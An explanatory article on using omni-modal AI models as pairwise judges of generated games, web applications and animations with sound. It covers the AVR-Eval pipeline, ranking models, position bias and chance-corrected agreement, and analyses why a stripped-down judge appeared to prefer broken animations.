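# Omni-modal models as pairwise judges of games, web pages and video with sound

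## What is an omni-modal pairwise judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An omni-modal model is an AI model that takes video, audio and text together as input. A judge is a model, or a pipeline of models, that assesses the quality of content. An omni-modal pairwise judge receives recordings of two candidates made for the same request, such as two versions of a platform game, and picks the better candidate. Each recording is a video, with any sound, of a candidate running or being played.

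Human raters usually make this choice. Their work is slow and expensive, particularly for video and audio, as Pu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Judge Anything*, a test of models as judges of text, images, video and sound. A model costs less, but its verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match people's. Measuring that match is hard because a high percentage of agreement can come from luck, the order of the candidates or the way the evaluator treats ties.

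### What the model receives

Language models work on tokens, small units of text that the model turns into numbers. An omni-modal model turns pictures and sound into tokens too. *OmniScope* (2026), a paper on compressing such input, describes the usual arrangement. The system cuts the video and its soundtrack into time windows of fixed length, puts each window's picture and sound tokens next to each other, and puts the windows in chronological order. The model processes these tokens together with the text of the request, so it can relate a sound to what was on screen at that moment.

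Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, for example, converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram (a chart of how strong each pitch is over time) and encodes it in steps of about 40 milliseconds, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). It then interleaves picture and sound in two-second chunks, with the pictures first. A later model in the series also adds timestamps in seconds to the input, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives its capacity as 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second. That is enough for several minutes of play, but a character that flickers for a third of a second can fall between two frames and be missing from the model's input.

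A vision-language model takes only images and text, but an evaluator can use one to judge a video by sampling frames and adding a transcript of the speech. This may lose little information for an interview. A platform game, however, often has no speech, so the transcript is empty and the model can't detect a missing jump sound or an explosion sound that plays two seconds late. An agreement rate measured on silent frames is therefore evidence only about how well the model judges images.

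### Why games and web applications are hard to score

Interactive content, such as a game or a web application, responds to a user's input. Thousands of different programs would satisfy a request like "build a simple chess game", and some would be much nicer to use than others. Pu and colleagues note that open-ended tasks often lack accepted marking criteria.

Reading the code is not enough to judge a game either. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a game that compiles without errors but whose animations do not match the player's movement, or which freezes when the scene changes. Anyone who plays it notices the fault within a minute. Broken output is any candidate that does not work as requested, from a black screen to a rule that fails halfway through play. Chi and colleagues also separate correctness from preference. An application can meet every stated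 requirement and still be unpleasant to use, and a broken application can look better than a working one.

### Side-by-side voting

The established method is to let people use both versions and vote. On WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, a user typed a request, two language models each built a web application, and the user tried both and voted for the better one. The operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), had collected more than 80,000 votes by the time it published an analysis of the site. Many of these votes came from the sample requests on the front page. Removing the duplicates cut one version of the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473 but barely changed the ranking.

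Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena in November 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). Its models work as agents that create and edit files over many steps. Voters weigh functionality, usability, fidelity to the request and taste (LMArena, *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*). LMArena started a new leaderboard because the old votes came from a different system. By 19 June 2026, the new leaderboard held 391,241 votes on 90 models (Arena, 2026). In *Multi-Agent Game Generation and Evaluation via Audio-Visual Recordings*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) set out to automate this kind of voting with AVR-Eval, an omni-modal judge that compares recordings with sound.

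Raters are asked which of two items is better, rather than for a mark out of five, so that their answers don't depend on how strictly they mark. Marks from different raters are comparable only if the raters share a scale. Suppose one rater gives two games a 4 and a 3, while a stricter rater gives them a 3 and a 2. Their marks differ on both games, but they agree about which game is better.

It is less clear that models also do better with pairs. Pu and colleagues conclude that the models they tested, GPT-4o and Gemini models from the same period, matched people more closely when comparing pairs than when scoring from 1 to 5. The averages in their abstract support this only for generated content, at 50.7% for pairs and 47.2% for scoring. For tasks that tested understanding, scoring did better, at 69.58% against 64.1% for pairs.

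Another weakness of comparisons is that the winner may still be terrible, and a judge that must always name a winner cannot report this. WebDev Arena let people vote "both bad", and 18% of all votes were of this kind, often because the code failed to compile or called a library that did not exist. Ties of all kinds, including "both bad", made up about 26% of votes.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns its votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public. The model gives each competitor *i* a positive strength, written s_i, and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

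P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose model A beats model C in two votes out of three, and C beats B in three votes out of five. If B has strength 1, then C has strength 1.5 and A has strength 3. The formula predicts that A would beat B in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of votes, even if nobody compared the two. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 6, 3 and 2 would give the same predictions. Real votes never fit this neatly, so the software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and attaches a confidence interval to each.

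A single score per competitor leaves out how its performance varies by category. In Arena's analysis of WebDev Arena, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked among the weakest models at building games but did much better in other categories. Games made up only 12.1% of requests, so a web leaderboard may be a poor guide to which model builds the best games.

The basic formula has no room for ties. A common workaround counts each tie as half a win for both sides. Davidson's version of the model, which Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out alongside the original, gives ties a probability of their own. It adds a third term to the denominator:

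P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = ν√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and setting it to 0 gives the basic formula. When ν = 0.5, two competitors of equal strength tie in 20% of votes. With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 62% of votes, B wins 21% and 18% are ties (rounded). A still wins three times as often as B, and ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

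Ameli and colleagues found that a single ν for all pairs was a poor fit to the votes on Chatbot Arena, the company's site for comparing chatbots, with errors above 10% on ties. They got a much closer fit by letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair. No version of the formula distinguishes a tie between two good games from a tie between two broken ones.

An automated judge can replace the voters. Its verdicts go into the same formula, so its mistakes can distort the resulting win rates.

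### Agreement and the order of the candidates

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the candidate that people picked. People do not always agree with each other, so the usual yardstick is human-human agreement, which is how often two people agree on the same comparisons. A judge with a 78% agreement rate does about as well as a second person would if two people agree on 80% of pairs, but poorly if they agree on 95%.

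A model judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if nothing is wrong with the measurement. Suppose there is a consensus choice for each pair, and each person picks it 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, while a judge that always picked the consensus choice would agree with any one person on 90%.

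In the set of 6,858 pairs that Chi and colleagues took from Code Arena, each pair has one label, from the user who wrote the request. Arena's votes alone therefore don't show how often two people would agree. Measuring that requires asking a second person to judge the same pairs.

Ties also change the agreement rate, sometimes by more than the difference between two judges, so a rate is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how ties were handled. Pu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare generated images, video and audio. It agreed with people 60.71% of the time when ties were a possible answer and 74.43% when ties were left out. Chi and colleagues removed all ties from their set.

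Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because it came first or second. The standard remedy is to run the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and average its agreement with people over both runs. Chi and colleagues do this for every pair, and AVR-Eval also runs both orders.

If each pair is shown in both orders, a judge that always picks the first candidate will choose A once and B once. People preferred one of the two, so exactly one of those answers is right. Over 500 pairs, the judge gets 500 of its 1,000 answers right, or 50%, however the original pairs were arranged. Without the swap, it would score 60% on any test where the better candidate came first in 60% of pairs.

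Judging each pair in both orders stops position bias from inflating the measured agreement with people, but it does not remove the bias. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 60% of pairs and agrees with people on 80% of those. On the other 40%, it follows position and scores 50%. Its agreement rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. A second judge could also score 68% while giving the same verdict in both orders on every pair. Evaluators can easily identify and discard the first judge's inconsistent verdicts, which leaves a smaller set with 80% agreement. They should therefore report how often the two orders gave the same verdict alongside the average agreement rate.

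### Correcting for chance

Two raters who mark at random will still agree sometimes. Chance-corrected agreement takes this out:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "expected" is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A value of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The best-known versions differ in how they estimate the expected agreement. Scott's π, used in the example below, pools both raters' marks and calculates how often two random draws from that pool would match.

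Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) report both kinds of figure in *Modality Maturity Index*, a benchmark from Meta. They gave three AI models tools for generating images, audio and video. Human annotators marked each output correct or incorrect without a list of criteria. Gemini 3 Flash marked the same outputs against criteria that people had written, and an output counted as correct only if it met every one. The judge received the output in one modality at a time, along with the request and any files that came with it. These marks were for single outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to pairwise comparisons.

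The last column below is calculated from the other two using the rearranged formula expected = (observed − corrected) / (1 − corrected). For video, this gives (0.744 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.63.

| Output | Items | Observed agreement | Scott's π | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 519 | 70.9% | 0.34 | 56% |
| Image | 415 | 66.5% | 0.28 | 53% |
| Audio | 284 | 73.6% | 0.45 | 52% |
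| Video | 281 | 74.4% | 0.31 | 63% |
| All | 1,499 | 70.8% | 0.41 | 51% |

Video has the highest observed agreement but one of the lowest values after correcting for chance, because its marks were lopsided. Chance agreement of 63% means that about three quarters of all the marks on video, counting the judge's and the annotators' together, were the same. For audio, the split was closer to 60–40. If the annotators' own marks on video split three to one, a judge that gave every clip the more common mark without watching it would have agreed with people about 75% of the time, slightly more than Gemini did.

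The evidence for ranking audio above video is weak. With about 280 items for each, the gap between 0.45 and 0.31 is only around one and a half standard errors, calculated roughly by treating the items as independent. Patel and colleagues also warn that the judge, a Gemini model, graded many outputs from its own family and may have favoured them. The figures do show that 74% agreement can contain very little information.

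The corrected value for all outputs together, 0.41 in the bottom row, is higher than the value for text, image or video alone. Lopsided marks in one category balance out those in another, which lowers expected agreement to about 51%. The judge then gets credit for differences between kinds of output. An evaluator who mixes games, landing pages and video clips should calculate the corrected value separately for each group.

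Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem. If each pair is judged in both orders and ties are not allowed, the candidate that people preferred comes first exactly half the time, so a judge whose picks are unrelated to quality would agree with people on 50% of comparisons. Agreement corrected for chance is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so 70% agreement becomes 0.40. Allowing ties brings the problem back, because a judge and a voter who both often say "tie" will often agree by chance.

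## How is a model prompted to compare two recordings?

AVR-Eval, which Jolicoeur-Martineau published in August 2025, compares two candidates in five steps:

1. A browser runs each candidate while a program records the picture and sound.
2. An omni-modal model describes each recording.
3. The same model decides which candidate is better, using a list of criteria.
4. A stronger text model reviews that answer and gives the final verdict.
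5. The models repeat the comparison with the candidates in the opposite order.

Older automatic measures of video don't suit this task. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), for example, measures how close generated videos are to a collection of real videos of the same kind. No such collection exists for a game that a model has just invented, and adding sound to the measure is even harder.

Suppose someone asks for a 2D platform game and gets two candidates. Game A has plain graphics but works. Game B has a beautiful title screen and cheerful music, but it freezes when the first level should start. Anyone who tried both would quickly choose A. The games and the model answers described below are invented.

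### Making the recordings

A recording program that only opened each page would often capture silence, because browsers tend to block sound until the user does something on the page. Beaufort's *Autoplay policy in Chrome* describes an exception for sites where the user often plays media, which Chrome measures by counting visits with more than seven seconds of unmuted playback. A newly generated game has no such history. Many games create their sound with Web Audio, a browser feature for generating and mixing sound in code. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, advises developers to assume that the browser may block this sound too until the first click or tap.

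Jolicoeur-Martineau's guidelines for the coding models that write the games require each game to fit in a single HTML file and open with a title screen. The title screen must have a large button with the ID "start-button", a label in the page's code that lets the browser find and press the button automatically, whatever it looks like. One press starts both the game and the sound.

Chrome also has a setting for testing that turns the blocking off. Sound could then play without a click, but the game would still be waiting on its title screen. The recording could also be misleading, because if a page is set to play music before the first click, the recording would include music that an ordinary visitor might never hear.

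A game does nothing until somebody plays it, so the guidelines require each game to include code that plays it automatically and "in a smart way". A person can take over by pressing F4. The guidelines also forbid pop-up alerts, probably because an alert halts the page until someone dismisses it. The code must run well on a computer without a graphics processor, so that a slow machine is less likely to make a good game look jerky.

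Most existing games have neither the labelled button nor an automatic player, so this method cannot record them without help. When Jolicoeur-Martineau compared generated games with human-made ones, a person played the human-made games and automatic players played the generated ones.

In the example, the browser presses the start button in both games. The recording of game A then shows a small figure running, jumping over gaps and collecting coins, with a sound for each jump. In game B the music starts, but the picture stops changing.

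The browser may also have logged an error message when B froze. AVR-Agent, the author's system for generating games, passes such messages to the coding model so that it can repair the game, but the omni-modal judge in AVR-Eval uses the picture and sound.

### What reaches the omni-modal model

The omni-modal model is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model from 2025 with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It receives a reduced version of each recording. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, the model's software first converts the sound to 16,000 samples per second. This removes frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so the model doesn't receive the highest frequencies of a cymbal crash.

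The picture loses detail too. The vision encoder cuts each frame into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges every four neighbouring squares into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A coin 20 pixels wide is smaller than the area one token covers. The model may still recognise the coin, but it has little visual detail about objects that small.

Whoever runs the model chooses how many frames it receives and whether it receives the sound. The example in the documentation for Transformers, a software library that runs such models, sets one frame per second and turns on the soundtrack with a separate option. Someone who forgot that option could have the model judge recordings without their sound and not notice.

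Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper does not give the length or frame rate of the recordings, and it describes the prompts but does not quote them in full. It links to a code repository for the implementation. Anyone repeating the procedure would need to set and publish these details, because they determine which faults the judge can detect.

Smoothness is particularly hard to judge when the model receives few frames per second. For example, one animation of a swinging pendulum might redraw 60 times a second and another only five times. At one frame per second, the model receives almost the same still pictures from both, so it can't tell which is smoother, although it may still give a confident answer.

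Game B's freeze is much easier to detect because, even at one frame per second, a 30-second recording contains more than 20 nearly identical frames after the click.

### The three prompts

AVR-Eval gives Qwen2.5-Omni-7B three prompts in one conversation. The first includes one candidate's video and sound and asks for a description. The second does the same for the other candidate. The third gives the criteria and asks which candidate is better. The model can use its two descriptions in its answer because they are already in the conversation.

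In the example, the first prompt contains the recording of game A, and the model describes a figure that runs across platforms and collects coins, with matching sound effects. The second prompt contains the recording of game B, and the model describes a colourful title screen, lively music and a picture that doesn't change after the click. The third prompt contains the criteria and the original request for a 2D platform game. The model responds that B has better graphics but only A shows any gameplay, and it picks A.

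Jolicoeur-Martineau gives two possible reasons for asking for the descriptions first. The descriptions may tie the later choice to what is in the recordings, which would reduce hallucinations (statements about things that are not there). The model has also probably had too little training on prompts that contain several videos and soundtracks. A sample training dialogue in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* fits the second reason, since each user message contains only one video, but one sample is weak evidence about the whole training set.

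The author tested this step by putting both recordings into a single prompt and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The judge then chose broken or mislabelled animations more often. Separate prompts therefore seem to help, but the reason is still conjecture. The single prompt removed the descriptions and put the two videos together, and either change could have caused the worse choices. An evaluator could test which change mattered by sending the recordings in separate messages without asking for descriptions.

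The order of the prompts may also affect the descriptions. The model describes the first recording before it receives the second, but it describes the second with the first still in the conversation. After watching game A, it might describe game B mainly by what B lacks, whereas it might have praised B's title screen if B had come first.

### The criteria

The criteria tell both models what "better" means. Four apply to all content, and games and animations each have two more.

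| Criterion | Used for | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the description | Games and animations | How well the content matches the request |
| Visual design | Games and animations | Whether the graphics and animation are appealing, and whether colours, shapes and layout go together |
| Audio quality | Games and animations | Whether music and sound effects fit the content and improve it |
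| Correct behaviour | Games and animations | Whether anything is broken |
| Gameplay quality | Games | How engaging and fun the game is |
| Quality of the automatic player | Games | How well the built-in player plays |
| Smoothness | Animations | How fluid the movement is, and how polished the timing |
| Creativity and originality | Animations | How creative and interesting the animation is |

The list has no weights, so how much each criterion counts depends on the models. In the example, game B might win on visual design and audio quality, but game A should win on correct behaviour, gameplay and the automatic player, and probably on fidelity too, since B never becomes a platform game.

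A less obvious fault could produce a much closer result. If game B ran normally but the door at the end of its first level never opened, it might lose only on correct behaviour and still win on graphics, music and apparent fun. Most people would find such a game useless, but the criteria don't require the winner to work. An evaluator who cares mainly about function should test it separately first and compare only the candidates that pass.

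The two criteria for games, fun and the quality of the automatic player, are also awkward to apply to a recording. A recording shows a game's pace and variety, but people also judge fun by how the controls feel, which a viewer cannot experience. The quality of the automatic player would not matter to someone playing the game themselves, as voters on Code Arena do. A clumsy automatic player can put a good game at a disadvantage, both because the game does badly on that criterion and because its recording shows less of the gameplay.

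This criterion is still useful for checking whether the coding model supplied a competent automatic player, as the guidelines ask. But if the aim is to predict which game people would prefer to play, it is better to leave the criterion out of the verdict and record the automatic player's performance separately.

### The text model's review

In AVR-Eval, a second model reviews the omni-modal model's choice before it becomes final. AVR-Eval passes the evaluation to Qwen3-32B, a larger text model from 2025, and asks which candidate is truly better by the criteria. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3-32b* page lists text as the model's only input and output, so the reviewer receives no video or audio from either game.

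Jolicoeur-Martineau added the review because omni-modal models were still worse than the best text models at reasoning and following instructions. *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights*, a summary of the omni-modal model's test results, gives some outside support for this. It reports that the model did worse on ten text benchmarks than Qwen2.5-7B, a text model of similar size. The reviewing model also has more than four times as many parameters as the omni-modal model.

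The review can correct a reasoning error. Suppose Qwen2.5-Omni-7B writes that game B never gets past its title screen, but picks B anyway because its graphics are prettier. Qwen3-32B receives that evaluation along with the criteria and changes the verdict to A because B shows no gameplay.

The reviewer is far less useful when the first model has missed something. Suppose the evaluation praises game B's polished title screen and lively music but doesn't mention that the game froze. The reviewer has no frames to check and nothing in the evaluation points to a fault, so it will probably confirm B. It could also overturn a correct choice if the evaluation described A badly.

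The author tested the review and the decision to compare candidates only in a version of the procedure that already lacked the separate descriptions. In that version, removing the review made a very large difference, while evaluating candidates one at a time instead of comparing them made almost none. The author compares candidates because a second one may give the model, which probably had no training in evaluating video games, something to anchor its choice. That is plausible, but these tests do not support it.

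Neither model is essential to the method. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that any omni-modal model can take the first role if it handles video, text and sound, including music and sound effects; many models handle only speech. Qwen has since released Qwen3-Omni and reports that it has the best results of any model on 22 of 36 audio and video benchmarks. A newer model might not need a text reviewer, which was added to compensate for a weakness of the 2025 models. An evaluator who changes the model should therefore test the procedure with and without the review.

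### Running both orders at temperature 0

AVR-Eval runs every comparison at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same recordings and prompts should produce the same answer each time. If the verdict changes after the recordings swap order, the likely cause is therefore the order rather than random token choice.

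This setting may not suit the reviewer. Qwen3-32B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 in this mode and 0.7 outside it. It warns against always taking the most probable token in thinking mode, because the answers can get worse and the model can repeat itself endlessly. Jolicoeur-Martineau does not say which mode the reviewer used. An evaluator could instead run the reviewer several times at the recommended temperature and take the majority verdict, though this would take more compute.

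Each comparison takes four model answers: two descriptions, one evaluation and one review. Judging a pair in both orders therefore takes eight. The procedure cannot simply reuse the descriptions from the first order, because the second description in each conversation may depend on what came before it.

In the example, the second run starts with the recording of game B. If the reviewer chooses A again, A has won both comparisons. If it chooses B, each game has won one, and the result looks the same as for two equally good games. The even score would be a mistake here, since only A works.

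### What the procedure leaves to chance

Setting the temperature to 0 removes randomness from the models' answers, but the games still vary between plays. Enemies may appear in different places, and the automatic player may take a different route. If a fault shows up in one play out of four, a single recording will miss it 75% of the time. Three recordings of separate plays will all miss it about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), assuming the plays are independent.

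More recordings will not help if the automatic player always gets stuck at the same point. Suppose the last of game A's three levels is impossible to finish, but the automatic player falls into the first pit every time. No recording will show the third level. The judge would be comparing only the first few seconds of the game, and might reject A for looking repetitive or prefer it because the serious fault never appeared.

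Each candidate's code includes its own automated player, so a recording reflects how well the game is played as well as how well it is made. If two coding models produced identical levels, graphics and sound, but one wrote a better player, that model's recording would show more of the game and would probably win. That result is fair under AVR-Eval's criteria, but it is weak evidence of which game a person would enjoy more.

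The same problem affects the comparison with human-made games. A skilled person can show off a human-made game's best features, while a generated game is played by whatever program the coding model wrote to play it. The human-made game may therefore win partly because it was played better.

An evaluator could reduce this problem by having the same outside player, either a person or a computer-use agent (a model that clicks, types and looks at the screen), play both games for the same length of time. The recordings might still show different parts of the games, so it would help to note how far the player got in each. A reader could then tell whether the judge compared two full levels or a full level and a title screen.

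## Why did a judge prefer broken output?

The full version of AVR-Eval chose a working animation over a broken one 99.09% of the time. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the separate descriptions and the text model's review, AVR-Eval chose the working animation only 9.09% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%. The most likely explanation is that something reversed the verdicts, either when the omni-modal model output its choice or when a program recorded it. The published details don't include enough to confirm this.

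### The three tests

The first test used five working animations: a bouncing ball, a rotating cube, fireworks, a swinging pendulum and a solar system. The judge compared each with 12 broken animations, seeing every pair in both orders, for a stated total of 120 comparisons. The author gives a black screen and a program that never gets past its title screen as examples of broken content.

The second test compared five working animations, again one of each type, with eight to ten animations of the wrong type, for 92 comparisons in total. If the request was for fireworks, the wrong animation might be a bouncing ball. It should lose even if it was well made, so the judge had to take the request into account.

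The third test paired nine working generated platform games with five high-quality human-made ones in 90 comparisons. The author assumed that the human-made games were better.

The full pipeline chose the correctly labelled animation 93.53% of the time and the human-made game 67.78% of the time.

The percentages for broken animations do not fit 120 comparisons. One loss in 120 would give 99.17%, while one loss in 110 gives the reported 99.09%. The reported standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varied between the five working animations, also fits one loss in 110. The results therefore probably cover 11 broken animations rather than 12. The counts below assume 110 comparisons and no ties, which would mean that the judge got one pair wrong in one order and right in the other.

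### What happened when steps were missing

The table shows the share of comparisons won by the working, correctly labelled or generated candidate, with the standard deviation in brackets. In the last column, lower is better if the human-made games really were superior.

| Separate descriptions | Candidates evaluated together | Text model's review | Working against broken | Correct against mislabelled | Generated against human-made |
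|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 99.09% (2.03) | 93.53% (4.42) | 32.22% (12.01) |
| No | Yes | Yes | 90.00% (9.85) | 80.02% (17.09) | 28.89% (16.91) |
| No | No | Yes | 90.91% (8.50) | 81.39% (16.99) | 28.89% (16.91) |
| No | Yes | No | 9.09% (6.43) | 3.25% (4.64) | 73.33% (16.58) |
| No | No | No | 9.09% (8.50) | 6.25% (8.20) | 77.78% (13.94) |

Putting both recordings into a single prompt raised losses to broken animations from 1 to 11 and losses to mislabelled animations from about 6 to about 18. Even so, the judge was right most of the time.

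Removing the reviewer as well had a much larger effect. The working animation fell from 99 wins to 10, and the correctly labelled one from about 74 to three. Generated games rose from 26 wins to 66 out of 90. All three win rates crossed 50%, and the same thing happened when the model evaluated the candidates one at a time.

The table has no row for separate descriptions without a reviewer, so it doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would choose well after describing each recording or still choose the broken animation nine times out of ten. The full pipeline's 99% doesn't show this either, because the reviewer could have corrected the choices.

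### Position bias and guessing

AVR-Eval judges every pair in both orders, so pure position bias would give 50%. Position bias can raise a bad result towards 50%, but it cannot lower a result to 9%.

Presentation order can explain little of this preference. The 110 comparisons come from 55 pairs, each judged in both orders. Working animations won only 10 comparisons, so the broken animation must have won both times in at least 45 pairs. In the test with mislabelled animations, the wrong one must have won both times in at least 43 of 46 pairs.

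Guessing also gives about 50%. To be wrong this consistently, a judge has to be able to tell the two candidates apart.

Unreadable answers are another possible explanation. If the program counted every answer it couldn't interpret as a loss for the working animation, the first two columns would fall. But the same rule would probably also have lowered the win rate of generated games, which more than doubled. If the program instead counted every unreadable answer as a vote for candidate A, the order swap would bring the result back to 50%.

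### Signs of a reversed verdict

Reversing every verdict of the unreviewed judge makes it a good judge. The next table shows the results of doing this for both versions without a reviewer, alongside the results of the matching reviewed versions.

| Version, all without separate descriptions | Working against broken | Correct against mislabelled | Generated against human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, no review, verdicts reversed | 90.91% | 96.75% | 26.67% |
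| Together, with review | 90.00% | 80.02% | 28.89% |
| One at a time, no review, verdicts reversed | 90.91% | 93.75% | 22.22% |
| One at a time, with review | 90.91% | 81.39% | 28.89% |

The first column matches almost perfectly. For candidates evaluated one at a time, even the standard deviation is 8.50 both with and without review, as it would be if every verdict had flipped. The last column is also close. The fit is worse for mislabelled animations, where the reversed verdicts do much better than the reviewed ones. If a reversal did occur, the reviewer corrected most of the verdicts in that test but also spoiled some good evaluations.

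The reviewer's success also shows that the omni-modal model had detected the faults. Qwen3-32B works from text alone, so to identify the working animation 90% of the time, it must have relied on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's written evaluations of the two recordings. Those evaluations therefore usually contained enough information to choose correctly, even though the verdicts taken directly from them were usually wrong.

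The program that extracted the verdict could have caused the reversal. As an invented example, suppose it took the last candidate mentioned as the winner. It would count "A is better than B" as a vote for B. After the order swap, it would count "B is better than A" as a vote for A, which is wrong again, so the swap would not catch the error. A reviewer that interpreted the sentence correctly, or that gave its own answer in a fixed format, would avoid the problem.

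The model itself could also have failed to follow instructions and named the wrong candidate after a sensible evaluation. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained an omni-modal model to compare clips with sound in *VA-Judger*, and they warn that such a model can give scores for individual qualities that contradict its final answer. They started with 4,390 easy pairs, partly to teach the model the answer format, because a base omni-modal model has not been trained to compare clips against a list of criteria.

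Mislabelling could explain the 9% score only if the model systematically mixed up what the labels mean. If it evaluated every pair correctly but labelled carelessly, naming a candidate at random, it would score 50%. To score 9%, it would have to name the wrong candidate about nine times in ten.

A third possibility is a mistake in the analysis. The script for the two unreviewed versions may have counted wins for the broken animation instead of the working one, which would produce the same pattern even if the judge chose correctly.

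### Could the model really have preferred broken animations?

A model that looks for visible defects might find several in a working animation and none on a black screen. The wording of the criteria could add to this bias. Most are questions about how good something is, but the one for correct behaviour is whether there are "any broken behaviors", so a "yes" is bad. A model that counted every "yes" in the candidate's favour would reward faults.

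Neither idea explains the test with mislabelled animations. If the judge had ignored the request and ranked the five types of animation by looks alone, the correct animation would have won every comparison when it was the best-looking type and none when it was the worst-looking. Averaged over the five types, it would have won about half the time, provided the rivals covered the types evenly and were of similar quality. A win rate of 3.25% means that the verdicts depended on the request but favoured the wrong animation.

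The same model behaved differently in another test. *Omni-Reward* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as a pairwise judge without a reviewer. The model wrote a critique of both candidates before giving its preference. Excluding ties, it agreed with the human labels on an average of 64.75% of pairs across nine tasks, with 63.09% for generated videos and 50.76% for generated audio. This agreement is weak, and for audio it is no better than guessing, but the model did not consistently prefer the worse candidate on any task.

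Those tests kept video and audio apart. *AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026) tested judges on edited clips, giving the model the picture, the sound or both, depending on what the edit was meant to change. Qwen2.5-Omni agreed with people on 60.4% of pairs. This figure may overstate agreement because it leaves out pairs that remained tied or on which the judge's direct comparison changed with the order, but it is still far above 9%.

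Neither test used broken animations or Jolicoeur-Martineau's prompts, so they don't rule out a preference for black screens. But they make a general preference for worse content very unlikely.

*Omni-Reward* does contain one result similar to AVR-Eval's. Qwen2-VL-7B, an older vision-language model, agreed with people on 68.03% of video pairs but only 12.08% of pairs of edited images. A model that judges videos reasonably well is unlikely to consistently prefer the edited images that people reject. The low score could come from counting unreadable answers as errors, or from a mix-up between the original image and the two edited ones. An evaluator who sees a two-way score far below 50% should check the prompt and the scoring program before drawing conclusions about the model.

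### Hallucinated descriptions

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B may also have described things that weren't in the recordings. It scored only 21.53 on *AVSCap* (2026), a test of how well models describe video with sound, compared with 35.29 for the newer and larger Qwen3-Omni-30B.

*AVI-Bench* (2026) compared models' results on several tasks when they received both picture and sound and when they received only one. Most models did better with only one. The paper's explanation is that models hallucinate when the two inputs conflict. A black screen with cheerful music is such a conflict, and a model might well infer from the music that a lively animation was playing.

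Hallucination is a good explanation for some of the errors that remained after review, and it fits the drop from 11 losses to one when the model described each recording separately. But it doesn't explain the reversal well, because invented details would usually make the verdicts less related to the recordings and move the score towards 50%. The invented details would also have misled the reviewer.

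### How to find the cause

Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't say in the paper how the program extracted a verdict from the model's response, or how it counted ties and unreadable answers. The procedure for one-at-a-time evaluation is especially unclear, because a model that has seen only one candidate can't pick the better of two. The program must have combined two evaluations, perhaps by comparing scores.

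Reading 20 of the saved answers would probably settle the question quickly. The reader would write down which candidate each answer favours, without looking at the recorded verdict. If the reader and the program disagree on most of them, the program is extracting verdicts incorrectly. If they agree but the reasoning in the answers favours the other candidate, the model is confusing the labels. If the answers and verdicts both favour the working animation, the win rates were calculated incorrectly.

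Running the missing version, with separate descriptions and no reviewer, would also help. A result near 9% would mean that the reviewer corrects the same problem in the full pipeline. If the result were near 90%, the problem would be specific to the shortened versions.

More recent work reports these details more carefully. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) used the judge from *VA-Judger* on pairs of clips in both orders. It gives the prompt's wording and the exact model version, and it counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Huang and colleagues report accuracy over all answers and over readable ones alone. A large gap between the two would show that a judge's problem was the answer format.

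### Limits of the 99% result

AVR-Eval is mainly used to compare games, but its test against broken output used only animations, so the result doesn't show how often it would choose a broken game. An animation more or less either plays or doesn't, while a game can run smoothly for a minute and then fail to register a collision or leave the player stuck in a wall.

The failures were also glaring, at least in the author's examples, and judges tend to do worse as the candidates become more alike. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of 200 pairs in a pilot study for their easy set, but on only 60% of 200 pairs of similar quality. Their study used generated clips rather than programs, but a high score on black screens is similarly weak evidence of how well a judge would handle close calls between two working games.

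The sample is also small. The 110 comparisons reuse about 16 animations, and each working animation appears 22 times, so one unusual animation could affect many results. With 50 working animations of different kinds, the rate might be a few points lower, or much lower if the model misjudges some styles.

The preference for human-made games is even harder to interpret. A person played these games but not the others, so the 67.78% partly reflects the quality of the play. A recording also doesn't show who is playing, so a human-made game could do well on the criterion for automatic players even though it had no automatic player.

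The right percentage is also unclear. A judge that matched human taste perfectly might choose the human-made game in 95% of comparisons, or in 70% if some of the generated games were good. Without the separate descriptions, AVR-Eval chose the human-made game slightly more often, in 64 of 90 comparisons instead of 61. The difference is too small to show which version is better, and these pairs have no human votes to check against.

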